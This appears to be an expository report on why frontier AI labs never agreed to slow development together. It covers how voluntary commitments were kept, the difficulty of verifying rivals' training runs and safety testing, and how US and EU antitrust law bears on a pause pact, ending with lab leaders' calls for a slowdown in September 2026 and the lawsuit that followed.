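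The Seoul commitments went further because they could in principle stop a training run. But no company's promise depended on another's, and a company about to reach its threshold could rewrite that threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other labs did not, and the Seoul commitments provided no penalty.

### What the companies did with their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had an insider threat programme, and looked for evidence in documents each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where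 the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct, because a company got no credit for precautions it kept private, and secrecy is sometimes sensible in security. Even so, Wang and colleagues concluded that the White House had made a basic mistake by not creating a mechanism to monitor the commitments or tell the public about them. They also found much of the wording too vague to establish what a company had to do.

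The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Belonging to a small group of rivals might improve behaviour, but the scores might also be higher because the largest developers have more safety staff and publish more documents. The six had also signed earlier than most of the others. The study cannot show what any company would have done without the commitments. OpenAI, for example, had hired outside experts to test GPT-4 before it made any commitments to the White House.

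The results from Seoul were similar. By March 2025, 20 companies had signed, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted only 12 with a published framework. The deadline led most of the leading developers to publish one, but the companies that missed it faced no penalty.

### Authority or ChatGPT

The White House had plenty of authority before ChatGPT. In May 2018 it invited executives from more than 30 companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, to a meeting on AI, where officials promised not to put barriers in the industry's way. The invitation was as hard to refuse as its 2023 invitation, but the government neither sought nor received any safety commitments.

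ChatGPT changed what the government wanted. WilmerHale's *White House Announces Initiatives to Promote “Responsible” AI Innovation* (2023) linked the May meeting to the rapid spread of AI tools and noted that the administration now seemed open to regulating them further. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* shows that by July officials were preparing an executive order and seeking legislation. The commitments were to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". A company that refused to sign would have had less influence over those regulations and would have made them look more necessary.

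So ChatGPT probably explains why there was a negotiation, and the government's authority explains how quickly it ended and how many companies signed. Meta is the best evidence that this authority mattered. It signed even though it had not been at the May meeting, its chief AI scientist was the sceptical LeCun, and it had just released the weights of a new model, Llama 2. The text made signing easier by requiring companies to protect only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so Meta could keep publishing its own.

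Public pressure without government backing achieved less. The open letter of March 2023 collected more than 30,000 signatures for a six-month pause, but no leading lab paused. The letter also asked for much more than the White House did, so the difference in results may not be due only to government backing.

### Minimum standards and restraint

A convener would probably find it easier to get labs to agree to minimum standards than to a limit on pace. A company that already tests its models gives up little by promising to do so, and loses little if a rival breaks the same promise. In the two-lab example, reducing the loss from holding back alone from 4 points to 1 lowers the trust threshold to 33%, just as early detection does. Shared precautions also protect careful companies from a scandal at a careless one, while a limit on pace takes away something they want.

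Amodei ranked possible agreements between governments in much the same order. In a September 2026 essay, described in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses was the most feasible. He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still. He hoped the labs would adopt both common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with democratic governments helping to coordinate them.

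Events that month gave restraint its best chance so far. The White House accord came seventeen days after the leaders of the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The labs had a convener, a text and a public list of signatories, but the accord did not address the pace of development.

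This convener did not want restraint, so the case doesn't prove that a convener can't obtain it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration feared losing its lead over China. Berkowitz reported that David Sacks, a former Trump official, had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and had said that otherwise their appeal was just a bid to capture the regulators. The administration had also disclosed the terms of its voluntary framework for vetting new models only to the companies that might take part, according to Forlini (2026). A lab outside that group could not see what its rivals had accepted.

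No government with real power over the American labs has asked them to slow down together, so nobody knows how they would respond. Before 2023, a capable convener could probably have got OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to agree on tests before release, since seven companies accepted something similar less than twelve weeks after the White House meeting. To limit the pace of development, the convener would also have had to want a slowdown, and in those years neither the American government nor the Partnership on AI did.

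## Why rivals' precautions could not be checked

Even if a government had persuaded the labs to agree to a slowdown in 2021, each lab would still have needed a reliable way to verify that its rivals were keeping their commitments. How hard this was to check would have depended on what the labs had agreed to limit.

### Four things a pact could have limited

| What a pact might limit | What a rival could see before 2023 | When |
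|---|---|---|
| Public release | The launch itself | The same day |
| Size of a training run | Figures the developer chose to publish | Usually months after the run |
| Safety testing | The developer's own summary, and the behaviour of any model on sale | At release or later |
| Secret research | Rumours and occasional leaks | By chance |

Precautions about public release were the easiest to check. In 2019 anyone could download each new version of GPT-2 and compare it with what OpenAI had promised. Private trials were harder to notice, and even an OpenAI director learned of Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India only by chance.

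Rivals knew a good deal about finished training runs, but only because developers published the details. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives the number of parameters, amount of training text and type of chip for OpenAI's GPT-3. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the training compute for models from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. But a developer could stop publishing these figures at any time, and OpenAI did so with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), released seven months after training finished, omits the model's size, hardware and training compute. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for the omissions.

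A lab could not see which safety tests a rival had skipped, or which problems the rival had found and ignored. It could read the rival's account of its tests and, once OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, try that model.

Unpublished research left the fewest traces, because a new training method can improve a model without extra chips or electricity. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) found that large models that use only a small part of their network at a time can need less than a tenth of the energy of conventional ones, with no loss of accuracy. A lab that kept a method like this secret could have obeyed a limit on computing and still pulled ahead.

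### Finding one training run in a data centre

GPT-3 is a good example of how little a large training run stood out. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Two of these go into predicting the next token, and four into working out how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI trained 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, so the total was

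6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 operations.

In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, Chuan Li of the cloud company Lambda assumed that each of OpenAI's chips could do 28 trillion operations a second. At that speed, training GPT-3 would take about 357 years on one chip, or 13 days on 10,000.

OpenAI's measurements, published by Patterson and colleagues, show that training GPT-3 on 10,000 chips for 14.8 days used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, an average of about 3.6 megawatts. Google as a whole averaged nearly 1,400 megawatts in 2019, so a similar run in its data centres would have raised its consumption by about a quarter of one percent for two weeks.

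A developer could make a run even less conspicuous by using fewer chips for longer. Google trained LaMDA on 1,024 chips over 57.7 days. According to *LaMDA* (2022), the run took 13% more operations than training GPT-3 but used only 451 megawatt-hours, an average power draw of about a third of a megawatt.

Rivals had even less information while a run was under way. An electricity meter measures a whole building, and a cloud company's data centres do work for many customers at once. Patterson and colleagues cite an NVIDIA estimate that 80% to 90% of the AI work in these data centres is running finished models rather than training new ones. An outsider would have had to pick out one customer's training run from everyone else's searches, translations and recommendations.

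The cloud company was better placed to check, since it knew who was renting its chips. Meta trained OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, in Microsoft's cloud between November 2021 and January 2022, using about 1,000 chips, according to Glenn K. Lockwood's *OPT 175B*. Microsoft could therefore have estimated the largest run Meta could do there. But Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, so it was not a neutral inspector, and Google trained its models in its own data centres, where no outside company kept the records.

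Counting a lab's chips does not reveal what the lab uses them for. At Li's speed, 10,000 chips could train GPT-3 28 times in a year, so each run would use less than 4% of the chips' time that year. An auditor who could account for 95% of the chips' work might still miss an entire run. A lab could also have passed off a forbidden run as experiments. Patterson and colleagues thought no one would be able to verify developers' reports about their preliminary work, which in one case used about as much computing as the final training.

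Outsiders could make large errors even when they had the published figures. *Carbontracker* (2020) estimated that training GPT-3 had used about 189 megawatt-hours, roughly a seventh of the amount OpenAI's measurements later implied. The estimate was too low mainly because it assumed the chips ran more than five times as fast as they did.

### No agreed definition of cheating

The labs had no agreed measure of what they might limit, so even full access to a rival's data centre would not have settled whether it was cheating. Parameter count and training computation could rank the same models in opposite orders. Google's Switch Transformer, from 2020, had 1.5 trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as GPT-3, but took only about a quarter as many operations to train. DeepMind's Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as its earlier model Gopher but took slightly more operations,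 so a limit of 100 billion parameters would have banned Gopher and allowed Chinchilla.

Training operations were also hard to count consistently. *LaMDA* gives 3.55 × 10^23 operations for Google's largest version, calculated from the speed of the chips and the length of the run. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives 5.54 × 10^23 for the same model, the figure produced by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. If an agreement had set a limit of 4.5 × 10^23, whether Google had complied would have depended on the counting method.

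Rivals' safety precautions were hard to check because there was no accepted test of whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon or deceive its developers. There was also no standard for how much testing was enough, so a lab that tested a model for two weeks and one that tested it for six months could both have claimed to have taken adequate precautions.

Vague rules also put honest labs at risk of being blamed. Suppose one lab in ten is cheating, and an inspection flags 80% of cheats but also 20% of honest labs. Only about 31% of the flagged labs would be cheating. If labs went back to racing whenever a rival failed an inspection, most pacts that collapsed would collapse by mistake. Askell and colleagues noted that some forgiveness can stop a misunderstanding from starting a cycle of distrust. But forgiveness gives a real cheat more time to build a lead.

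### What researchers proposed in 2020

People at the labs knew about these problems. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020) made ten proposals to help AI developers prove what they said about their work. One question behind it was how a developer could verify that its competitors would follow best practices instead of cutting corners. The 59 authors included Amanda Askell, Jack Clark and other OpenAI staff, and people from Google Brain and the Partnership on AI. None listed DeepMind, Facebook or Microsoft as an affiliation.

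| Proposal | What it could contribute | What existed in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits by third parties | An independent check on a lab's claims | No established methods for AI |
| Red teams, which attack a system to find its flaws | Evidence that a lab looks for dangers | Teams at some labs, with few shared methods |
| Rewards for reporting bias and safety flaws | Scrutiny by outsiders | Common for security bugs, but no formal process for AI |
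| Sharing of AI incidents | Knowledge of what goes wrong | A pilot database |
| Audit trails | A record of how a lab built a system | Logging tools, but no standards for AI |
| Interpretability research | Insight into how a model reaches its answers | Early research, without an agreed definition |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Checks that do not expose private data | Working tools that few developers could use |
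| Secure hardware | Proof of what a chip is running | Available on ordinary chips, not specialised AI chips |
| Precise measurement of computing | A way to spot unreported projects | Internal monitoring, but no common standard |
| Computing power for academics | Independent tests of large systems | Much less than companies had |

Precise measurement would have been most useful for a limit on training. An auditor could have compared a lab's total computing capacity with what it reported using and asked about the difference. Secure hardware could have helped confirm the answer through remote attestation, in which a computer uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running, and someone elsewhere can check the signature.

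Secure hardware already worked on a small scale. Researchers had trained an image-recognition model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of an ordinary processor. Each pass through the data took 12.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. However, frontier labs needed thousands of faster, more specialised chips, and manufacturers would have had to design new security features for them.

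The paper mostly recommended further work, so it did not give the labs a system they could have adopted that year. It asked for a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits, and for at least one lab to measure the computing behind a single project in detail. An appendix on military AI lists four conditions that help arms control succeed: a clear line between what is banned and what is allowed, a weapon whose horror outweighs its military value, a way to check compliance, and a small number of countries that must agree. The only condition the AI labs clearly met was a version of the last, since only four owners had to agree.

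### Inspection and trade secrets

A thorough inspector would also have learned much of what a competitor wanted to know. Training logs, for example, show which methods worked and which failed, and could save a rival months of experiments. Inspections could also have revealed how close the race was, and in the 2013 race model, this knowledge can make labs take more risks.

Brundage and colleagues thought labs had good reasons to protect commercial secrets, but warned that developers could also use secrecy to evade scrutiny. One solution was an independent auditor with secure access to private information, who could tell rivals whether a lab had kept its promise without revealing how its model worked. Encrypted computation might also let an auditor examine a model without seeing its contents, though this requires extra computing.

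Labs that relied on an auditor to check their rivals would have had to trust the auditor. A firm that depends on a lab for its income has a reason to be lenient, and in 2022 many of the people qualified to assess a frontier model either worked at a frontier lab or might have wanted to work at one. Brundage and colleagues hoped that auditors' need for a good reputation would keep them honest, as it does in accounting. But accountants also have agreed rules for what counts as profit, and there were no agreed rules for judging whether a model was safe.

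Besides its commercial interest in secrecy, OpenAI had a safety reason to withhold the details of GPT-4 if they could have helped a careless developer build a similar model. That was a good argument against showing them to a rival, but a weaker one against showing them to a neutral auditor. OpenAI accepted this distinction in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, where it said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to give further technical details to additional third parties.

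### What inspectors could check now

More recent research focuses on chips and data centres, which are much easier to find than ideas. Brundage and colleagues had already pointed out that people can count and track chips, whereas they can copy code and models with almost no effort.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors might monitor a ban on large training runs. They would confirm the number and type of chips in each data centre, then stop monitoring any centre that could not support a large run. In the rest, they would need to tell forbidden training from permitted work. Switching off the chips instead would be very disruptive, because people might depend on the services they run.

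*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes several overlapping checks. Cameras could help ensure that nobody tampers with chips or takes them elsewhere, and inspectors could look for undeclared data centres. Power use might show whether chips are training a model or running a finished one. Employees could report violations. Some cover stories would be suspicious in themselves, such as a major AI company claiming it used $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations.

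Cameras, chip counts and whistleblower programmes need no scientific breakthrough, but they need permission to enter data centres and protection for people who report cheating. It is less certain that inspectors could tell one kind of computing from another.

Both papers also acknowledge that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites, so a data centre that looks harmless could be contributing to a forbidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers an extreme case in which thousands of consumer devices could be used for training, which would defeat checks that focus on AI chips. Whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip could still expose training on relatively small clusters. None of these methods would reveal much about how carefully a lab tests its models, or about discoveries that need little computing.

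Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose using tests for dangerous capabilities to decide when labs should pause work on frontier models, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers are told so that they can pause work on similar models. They resume once the model meets agreed safety thresholds. In one version, a shared auditor runs the tests and decides when a pause begins. The proposal would give labs a much clearer rule than "avoid cutting corners", but only if the tests were reliable and the labs could agree on which models were similar.

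### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, a research group within Anthropic, set out what a credible pause would need. Their essay, *When AI builds itself*, is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. On 4 June, Axios reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that the company planned to discuss the subject with lawmakers.

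The essay sets these conditions for a meaningful slowdown or pause:

- Several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each lab can verify that the others have stopped.
- The agreement specifies what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles these questions.

Anthropic said that if the means of verification existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A clear public statement like this gives rivals some reason to expect cooperation, but Anthropic stated only an expectation, which is weaker than a promise. It risked little by doing so while no verification system existed, and it did not say what evidence it would accept.

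Anthropic also explained why a verification system would be hard to build. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, the chips and data have many legitimate uses, and a lab that secretly kept training during a pause could take the lead. The essay cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that countries can verify limits on complex technology, but adds that such systems took decades to build and that AI developers do not have that long.

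The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that even if governments could reliably detect violations, they could not enforce a pause on a powerful country that refused to comply. It also objects that a working pause would require worldwide surveillance and control of computing.

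The point about enforcement is strong for governments but weaker for labs in a single country, where a court or regulator could punish a company for breaking the rules. Early detection also makes restraint safer even without outside punishment, and Brundage and colleagues noted that countries usually enforce arms control themselves by threatening to respond in kind. The cost of surveillance is harder to dismiss, especially if inspectors had to look for training spread across many small sites.

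### Why there was no pact on releases

Verification problems do not explain why the labs failed to agree on something as simple as when to release a model. OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Anthropic could have promised to give one another 60 days' notice before opening a chatbot to the public. A launch without notice would have been obvious, so they would not have needed inspectors or access to anyone's computers.

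Such a promise would also have required little trust. A lab with a finished chatbot could have launched it soon after a rival broke the agreement, so it would have lost less than a lab that had stopped training. A rule requiring notice might also have dispelled the false rumour that preceded ChatGPT, since OpenAI could have asked Anthropic why it had received no notice.

A defender of the verification explanation could reply that rivals would see a launch only after it happened, when the company that broke the agreement might already have won the customers. A more serious problem is that delaying a release does not stop training. A lab could keep its promise and secretly build a stronger model during the delay, so a release pact would have done little to reassure a leader who mainly feared that a rival would reach AGI first. The public could also see how long a lab had waited, but not whether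 it had used the time to make its model safer.

These are good reasons to expect only modest benefits from a release pact, but they do not explain why nobody seems to have proposed one. Some safety checks were also possible. OpenAI, AI21 Labs and Cohere were all selling access to language models when they published their joint recommendations in June 2022. They could have agreed to run a few tests on one another's models and publish the results, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did three years later.

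The difficulty of verification was a serious obstacle to agreements limiting training and research, but only a minor one to agreements on notice of releases or shared tests of models already on sale. Even for training limits, there is no record of a lab offering terms and then withdrawing them because it could not check on its rivals. If the labs had begun negotiating, they would have had a strong reason to pay for the audits and measurements that Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020, so the lack of good verification tools in 2022 was partly a result of the lack of negotiations as well as an obstacle to them.

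## Antitrust law and the fear of it

Rival labs that had agreed on limits and a way to check them would still have needed legal advice on whether they could sign. Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, exists to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less, and a pact to build AI more slowly would be such an agreement. By 2026 lab leaders were calling the law an obstacle and asking the US government to relax it. It is much less clear that the law stopped any lab from joining a pact before 2023.

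### What counts as an illegal agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Anyone who brings a case must prove an agreement, though not necessarily a written one, because courts can infer a shared understanding from messages and behaviour. A company that decides alone to hold back a product does not break section 1, even if it is watching its rivals and would release the product if they did. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour alone does not prove a conspiracy. The labs that kept their chatbots private in 2022 were therefore safe under section 1, as long as each had made its own decision.

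Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are usually per se illegal, which means a court condemns them without considering their purpose.

Antitrust law treats agreements to limit output this harshly because they remove the main check on a company that offers its customers less. Customers can switch to a rival when one company cuts production or stops improving its product, but not when all the rivals do so together. A mutual restraint agreement depends on the same effect, because holding back is viable for a lab only if its competitors don't take its customers while it waits.

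Antitrust law makes a narrow exception for restraints that a product cannot exist without. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives the example of sports leagues, whose teams must agree on rules before they can play each other. Labs would find it hard to use this exception for an agreement to pause, since they were already building models without one.

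The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue. The Justice Department can also prosecute executives, who face up to ten years in prison. Private plaintiffs who win receive treble damages (three times their losses) plus legal fees. Suppose a million subscribers pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and a court finds that a six-month pause made the service worth 10% less during those months. The subscribers would have lost $12 million, and the labs would owe them $36 million.

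### The European version

Article 101 of the EU treaty is the counterpart of section 1, and it covers American companies that do business in Europe. It forbids, for example, agreements that limit "technical development", so its wording would cover an agreement to limit AI research. Hua and Belfield (2021) point out in *AI & Antitrust* that fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover and that private claims can cost even more.

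The European Commission enforced this part of the article in July 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. AI labs would have been holding back a technology they considered dangerous rather than one that protected the public, but the case showed that companies could break the law by agreeing on the pace of technical progress, even if they didn't fix prices.

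Unlike American law, Article 101 has a written exemption for agreements that improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used the exemption to let manufacturers with more than 90% of European washing machine sales agree to stop making the least efficient models. It counted the reduction in pollution as one of the benefits. Labs could have cited that decision to support a ban on models that failed a safety test. A halt to all frontier training would have been much harder to defend, because it would have left little competition.

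Google had much more to lose than OpenAI, and its lawyers had good reason to be more nervous. Alphabet's revenue in 2021 was about $258 billion, so the maximum European fine would have been nearly $26 billion. If OpenAI had reached its 2022 revenue goal of $100 million, its maximum would have been $10 million. Actual fines are usually far below the limit, but the Commission had already fined Google three times in other competition cases between 2017 and 2019, and the Justice Department sued it in 2020 over its dominance of internet search.

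### Why a safety defence may fail

The labs would naturally argue in their defence that a slowdown makes everyone safer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and design dangerous structures. This is close to the worry that an AI race would lead labs to neglect safety. In the passage Felstead quotes, the Court called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

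The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so judges applying the rule of reason could not ask whether competition was good for a particular industry. It did not find that price competition among engineers was safe. An industry that believed it needed an exception had to ask Congress for one.

The ruling means labs might lose even if they persuaded a court to apply the rule of reason. A judge might accept benefits to competition, such as a common test that helps customers compare models, but refuse to count a lower risk of catastrophe. Antitrust specialists disagree about how far the ruling goes. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of anonymous expert opinions, one respondent thought it arguably prevented courts from weighing safety against competition at all. Another thought the rule of reason could deal with legitimate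 cooperation.

Labs could argue that their case differs from the engineers' because the society's ban covered every project, however simple, while a pause could apply only to models that had failed a test for dangerous abilities. Felstead adds that the harm from AI could be catastrophic and fall on people who never bought the product, which might make a court more sympathetic. But a company's chief lawyer would have to decide whether to risk years of litigation to test these arguments.

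### Which pacts carried the most risk

The most detailed study of the problem published before 2023 was by Hua, a competition lawyer, and Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They examined 14 forms of cooperation under European law. Some were for the distant future, such as the assist clause and the windfall clause, which is a promise to share extreme profits from AI with society. Others could start immediately, including information exchanges, mutual monitoring and common standards. Hua and Belfield concluded that labs could use these strategies without serious legal trouble if they structured them carefully.

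Felstead took a similar view of most safety cooperation under American law, but considered an agreement to pause much riskier. The table ranks five possible agreements by their risk under section 1.

| Possible pact | Main legal concern | Likely standard | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause that the law requires | None under section 1, because the labs are obeying a law | Not applicable | Very low |
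| Sharing safety research | Labs might reveal prices or product plans | Rule of reason | Low |
| Common safety standards | Large labs might write rules that exclude small ones | Rule of reason | Low to moderate |
| Agreed release delays | Customers get new products later | Possibly per se | High |
| A joint pause in development | Labs stop improving the products they compete on | Possibly per se | Highest |

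Sharing safety research carries little antitrust risk, partly because Congress has protected joint research since 1984. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their venture also face single rather than treble damages. Labs could probably have used the Act to design tests together or to compare methods for making models more reliable. Organisations that write technical standards get similar protection.

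The Act does not protect agreements that restrict how the partners market or distribute their products, so Felstead thinks it would probably not cover a pause. He suggests that Congress could add an exception for temporary pauses in response to specific dangers.

An agreement to delay releases would have carried less antitrust risk than a pause because labs could have kept improving their models while they waited. Even a promise to give rivals 60 days' notice of a launch, which would have been easy to check, could have raised antitrust concerns. Felstead lists planned release dates among the facts competitors should be wary of exchanging, because a lab that knows its rival will launch nothing before June has less reason to hurry. A lab could have reduced the risk by announcing its own dates publicly without asking others to do the same, but then its rivals would have had no obligation to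 reciprocate.

The assist clause is hard to classify under antitrust law. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) explains that OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but that it had also promised to start assisting the other project. The other lab would presumably have to accept that help, which might create an agreement between competitors to produce less. If the two labs merged instead, regulators would examine the deal under merger law. Hua and Belfield noted that carrying out the clause could effectively shut down a company's business.

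### How a working pause incriminates its members

A pause is more likely to last if the labs commit to it clearly, report to one another, allow inspections and penalise cheats. Felstead points out that these same measures would help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement and what its terms were.

An agreement that met the five tests for mutual restraint would help an antitrust plaintiff. The plaintiff would want to show that two or more rivals had accepted a specific limit and that each had held back because the others promised to. Inspection reports would provide evidence of all this, and a penalty for cheating would make it hard for the labs to claim that each had acted alone. A vague statement such as the Asilomar AI Principles is both legally safe and ineffective because nobody can tell what the signatories have agreed to do.

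Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's proposal for pauses triggered by dangerous-capability tests has four versions, which Felstead assesses in turn:

- Each lab pauses voluntarily, under public pressure. There is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but a lab can resume whenever it likes.
- The labs sign a contract to pause. This carries a considerable risk of per se illegality.
- Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tells all of them to pause if one lab's model fails. The auditor's independence might help persuade a court to use the rule of reason, but one lab's failure would still stop its competitors' work.
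- A law or regulation requires the pause. The labs then break no antitrust law by complying.

A contract with a shared auditor is probably the best option for labs without government support. It could work even if the labs never spoke to each other, as long as the tests left the auditor no discretion to favour any lab. But a lab would sign only if it knew that its rivals were signing too, and a plaintiff could use that knowledge as evidence of a common plan.

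In the two-lab game, an expected legal cost of 1 point raised the trust threshold from 0.67 to 0.80. If the cost were 2 points, a lab would gain nothing by holding back even if it were certain that its rival would too. Better inspections make it safer to trust a rival, but they also raise the expected legal cost by increasing the chance of losing in court.

### Whether the law deterred anyone before 2023

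Google had already faced legal action over an agreement with rivals. In September 2010 the Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing not to recruit one another's staff. The companies settled and promised that for five years they would not make such agreements. About 64,000 employees then sued, and the companies, together with Lucasfilm, paid $435 million. Emails in that case showed that Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, wanted a colleague to discuss the arrangement with competitors verbally, because a paper trail could lead to a lawsuit.

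Schmidt was Google's chairman when he attended DeepMind's safety board meeting at SpaceX in August 2015. A few weeks later, a judge gave final approval to the largest part of the settlement, $415 million. Google's leaders therefore had a recent reason to avoid anything that looked like a private deal with a competitor.

OpenAI and DeepMind were fighting over researchers that December, and they might have reduced the hostility by agreeing not to recruit each other's staff. The case also ruled that out, because Google had just paid to settle claims over the same kind of agreement. In 2016 the Justice Department warned that it would start treating such agreements as crimes.

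The case over Google's recruitment agreements is good evidence that Google had reason to fear antitrust law, but it doesn't show that this fear prevented a safety pact. The agreements held down employees' pay and had no safety purpose. Google also joined the Partnership on AI with its largest competitors in 2016, so the case had not deterred it from all cooperation.

OpenAI's behaviour suggests that it worried less. It published the assist clause in 2018 and wrote openly in 2019 that its staff had talked with groups that had replicated GPT-2. A company that feared an antitrust case would probably not have publicized talks with other developers about when to publish. But GPT-2 was free, so OpenAI may have seen little legal danger. In 2022 it issued joint recommendations with AI21 Labs and Cohere, which both sold competing models, although joint advice on safe use carries far less legal risk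 than a joint delay.

Researchers close to the labs knew about the issue. Hua and Belfield cited earlier work relevant to AI and competition law, including Askell and colleagues' 2019 paper on cooperation and the 2020 proposals for verifying developers' claims, which Belfield co-wrote. But Hua and Belfield described the conflict as "underexplored" in research on AI governance. If the labs had spent years negotiating a pact that their lawyers kept rejecting, the subject would probably have received more attention by 2021.

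Hua and Belfield also warned that uncertainty alone could deter companies, even if no regulator ever investigated them. Such deterrence leaves few traces, because an executive trained not to discuss product plans with competitors may never raise the idea of a pact. Executives also intended some conversations to leave no record, as Schmidt's preference for word of mouth shows.

Requests for official guidance are better evidence, because a company that asks whether it may do something is probably considering it. Felstead reports that by 2024 Anthropic had asked the US government to clarify how AI companies could cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. The request is a sign of real concern, but it came after ChatGPT's release, when many more people were discussing slowdowns and common standards.

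Labs had more antitrust guidance before 2023 than in 2025. From 2000 until December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines in place on collaboration between competitors. Under these guidelines, the agencies generally did not challenge a research collaboration if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. The guidelines would not have protected a pause, but they offered some reassurance about joint safety research. A lab could also have asked the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a specific plan, though the letter would not have prevented private lawsuits.

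### The DNA companies' agreement

Companies that make DNA to order faced the same laws and still agreed on safety rules. The DNA they sell could help a terrorist build a dangerous virus. In November 2009, five American and German companies with about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to compare every gene order with a database of dangerous organisms, check who the customer was and keep records for at least eight years.

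The agreement carried some legal risk, because competitors who jointly refuse to serve certain customers may be organising a boycott. But it did not limit how much DNA the companies sold, how fast they delivered it or what they charged. Each company screened its own orders. The US government also wanted screening and published draft guidance the same month, so the companies had little reason to fear it would sue them for cooperating.

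By 2022 several AI companies were selling access to language models. They could have made a similar agreement to verify customers who wanted to use the models for sensitive work, keep records and refuse dangerous requests. The joint recommendations of June 2022 set no specific standard for screening customers.

The DNA companies had an easier problem than the AI labs, because governments had already listed many of the organisms they considered dangerous. The companies also lost only the money spent on screening and a small number of suspicious orders. Their agreement is therefore a good precedent for shared precautions, but not for a pause. It did not stop customers from going to a company outside the consortium.

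### The test in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on companies to slow the rate at which they made models more capable. Under his plan, Anthropic would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees had. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate, and their governments would later seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Newsday, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

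Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly responded in agreement the same day. According to Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Altman said on 14 September that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

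On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic* they allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want treble damages, an order to stop the coordination and permission to represent subscribers across the country.

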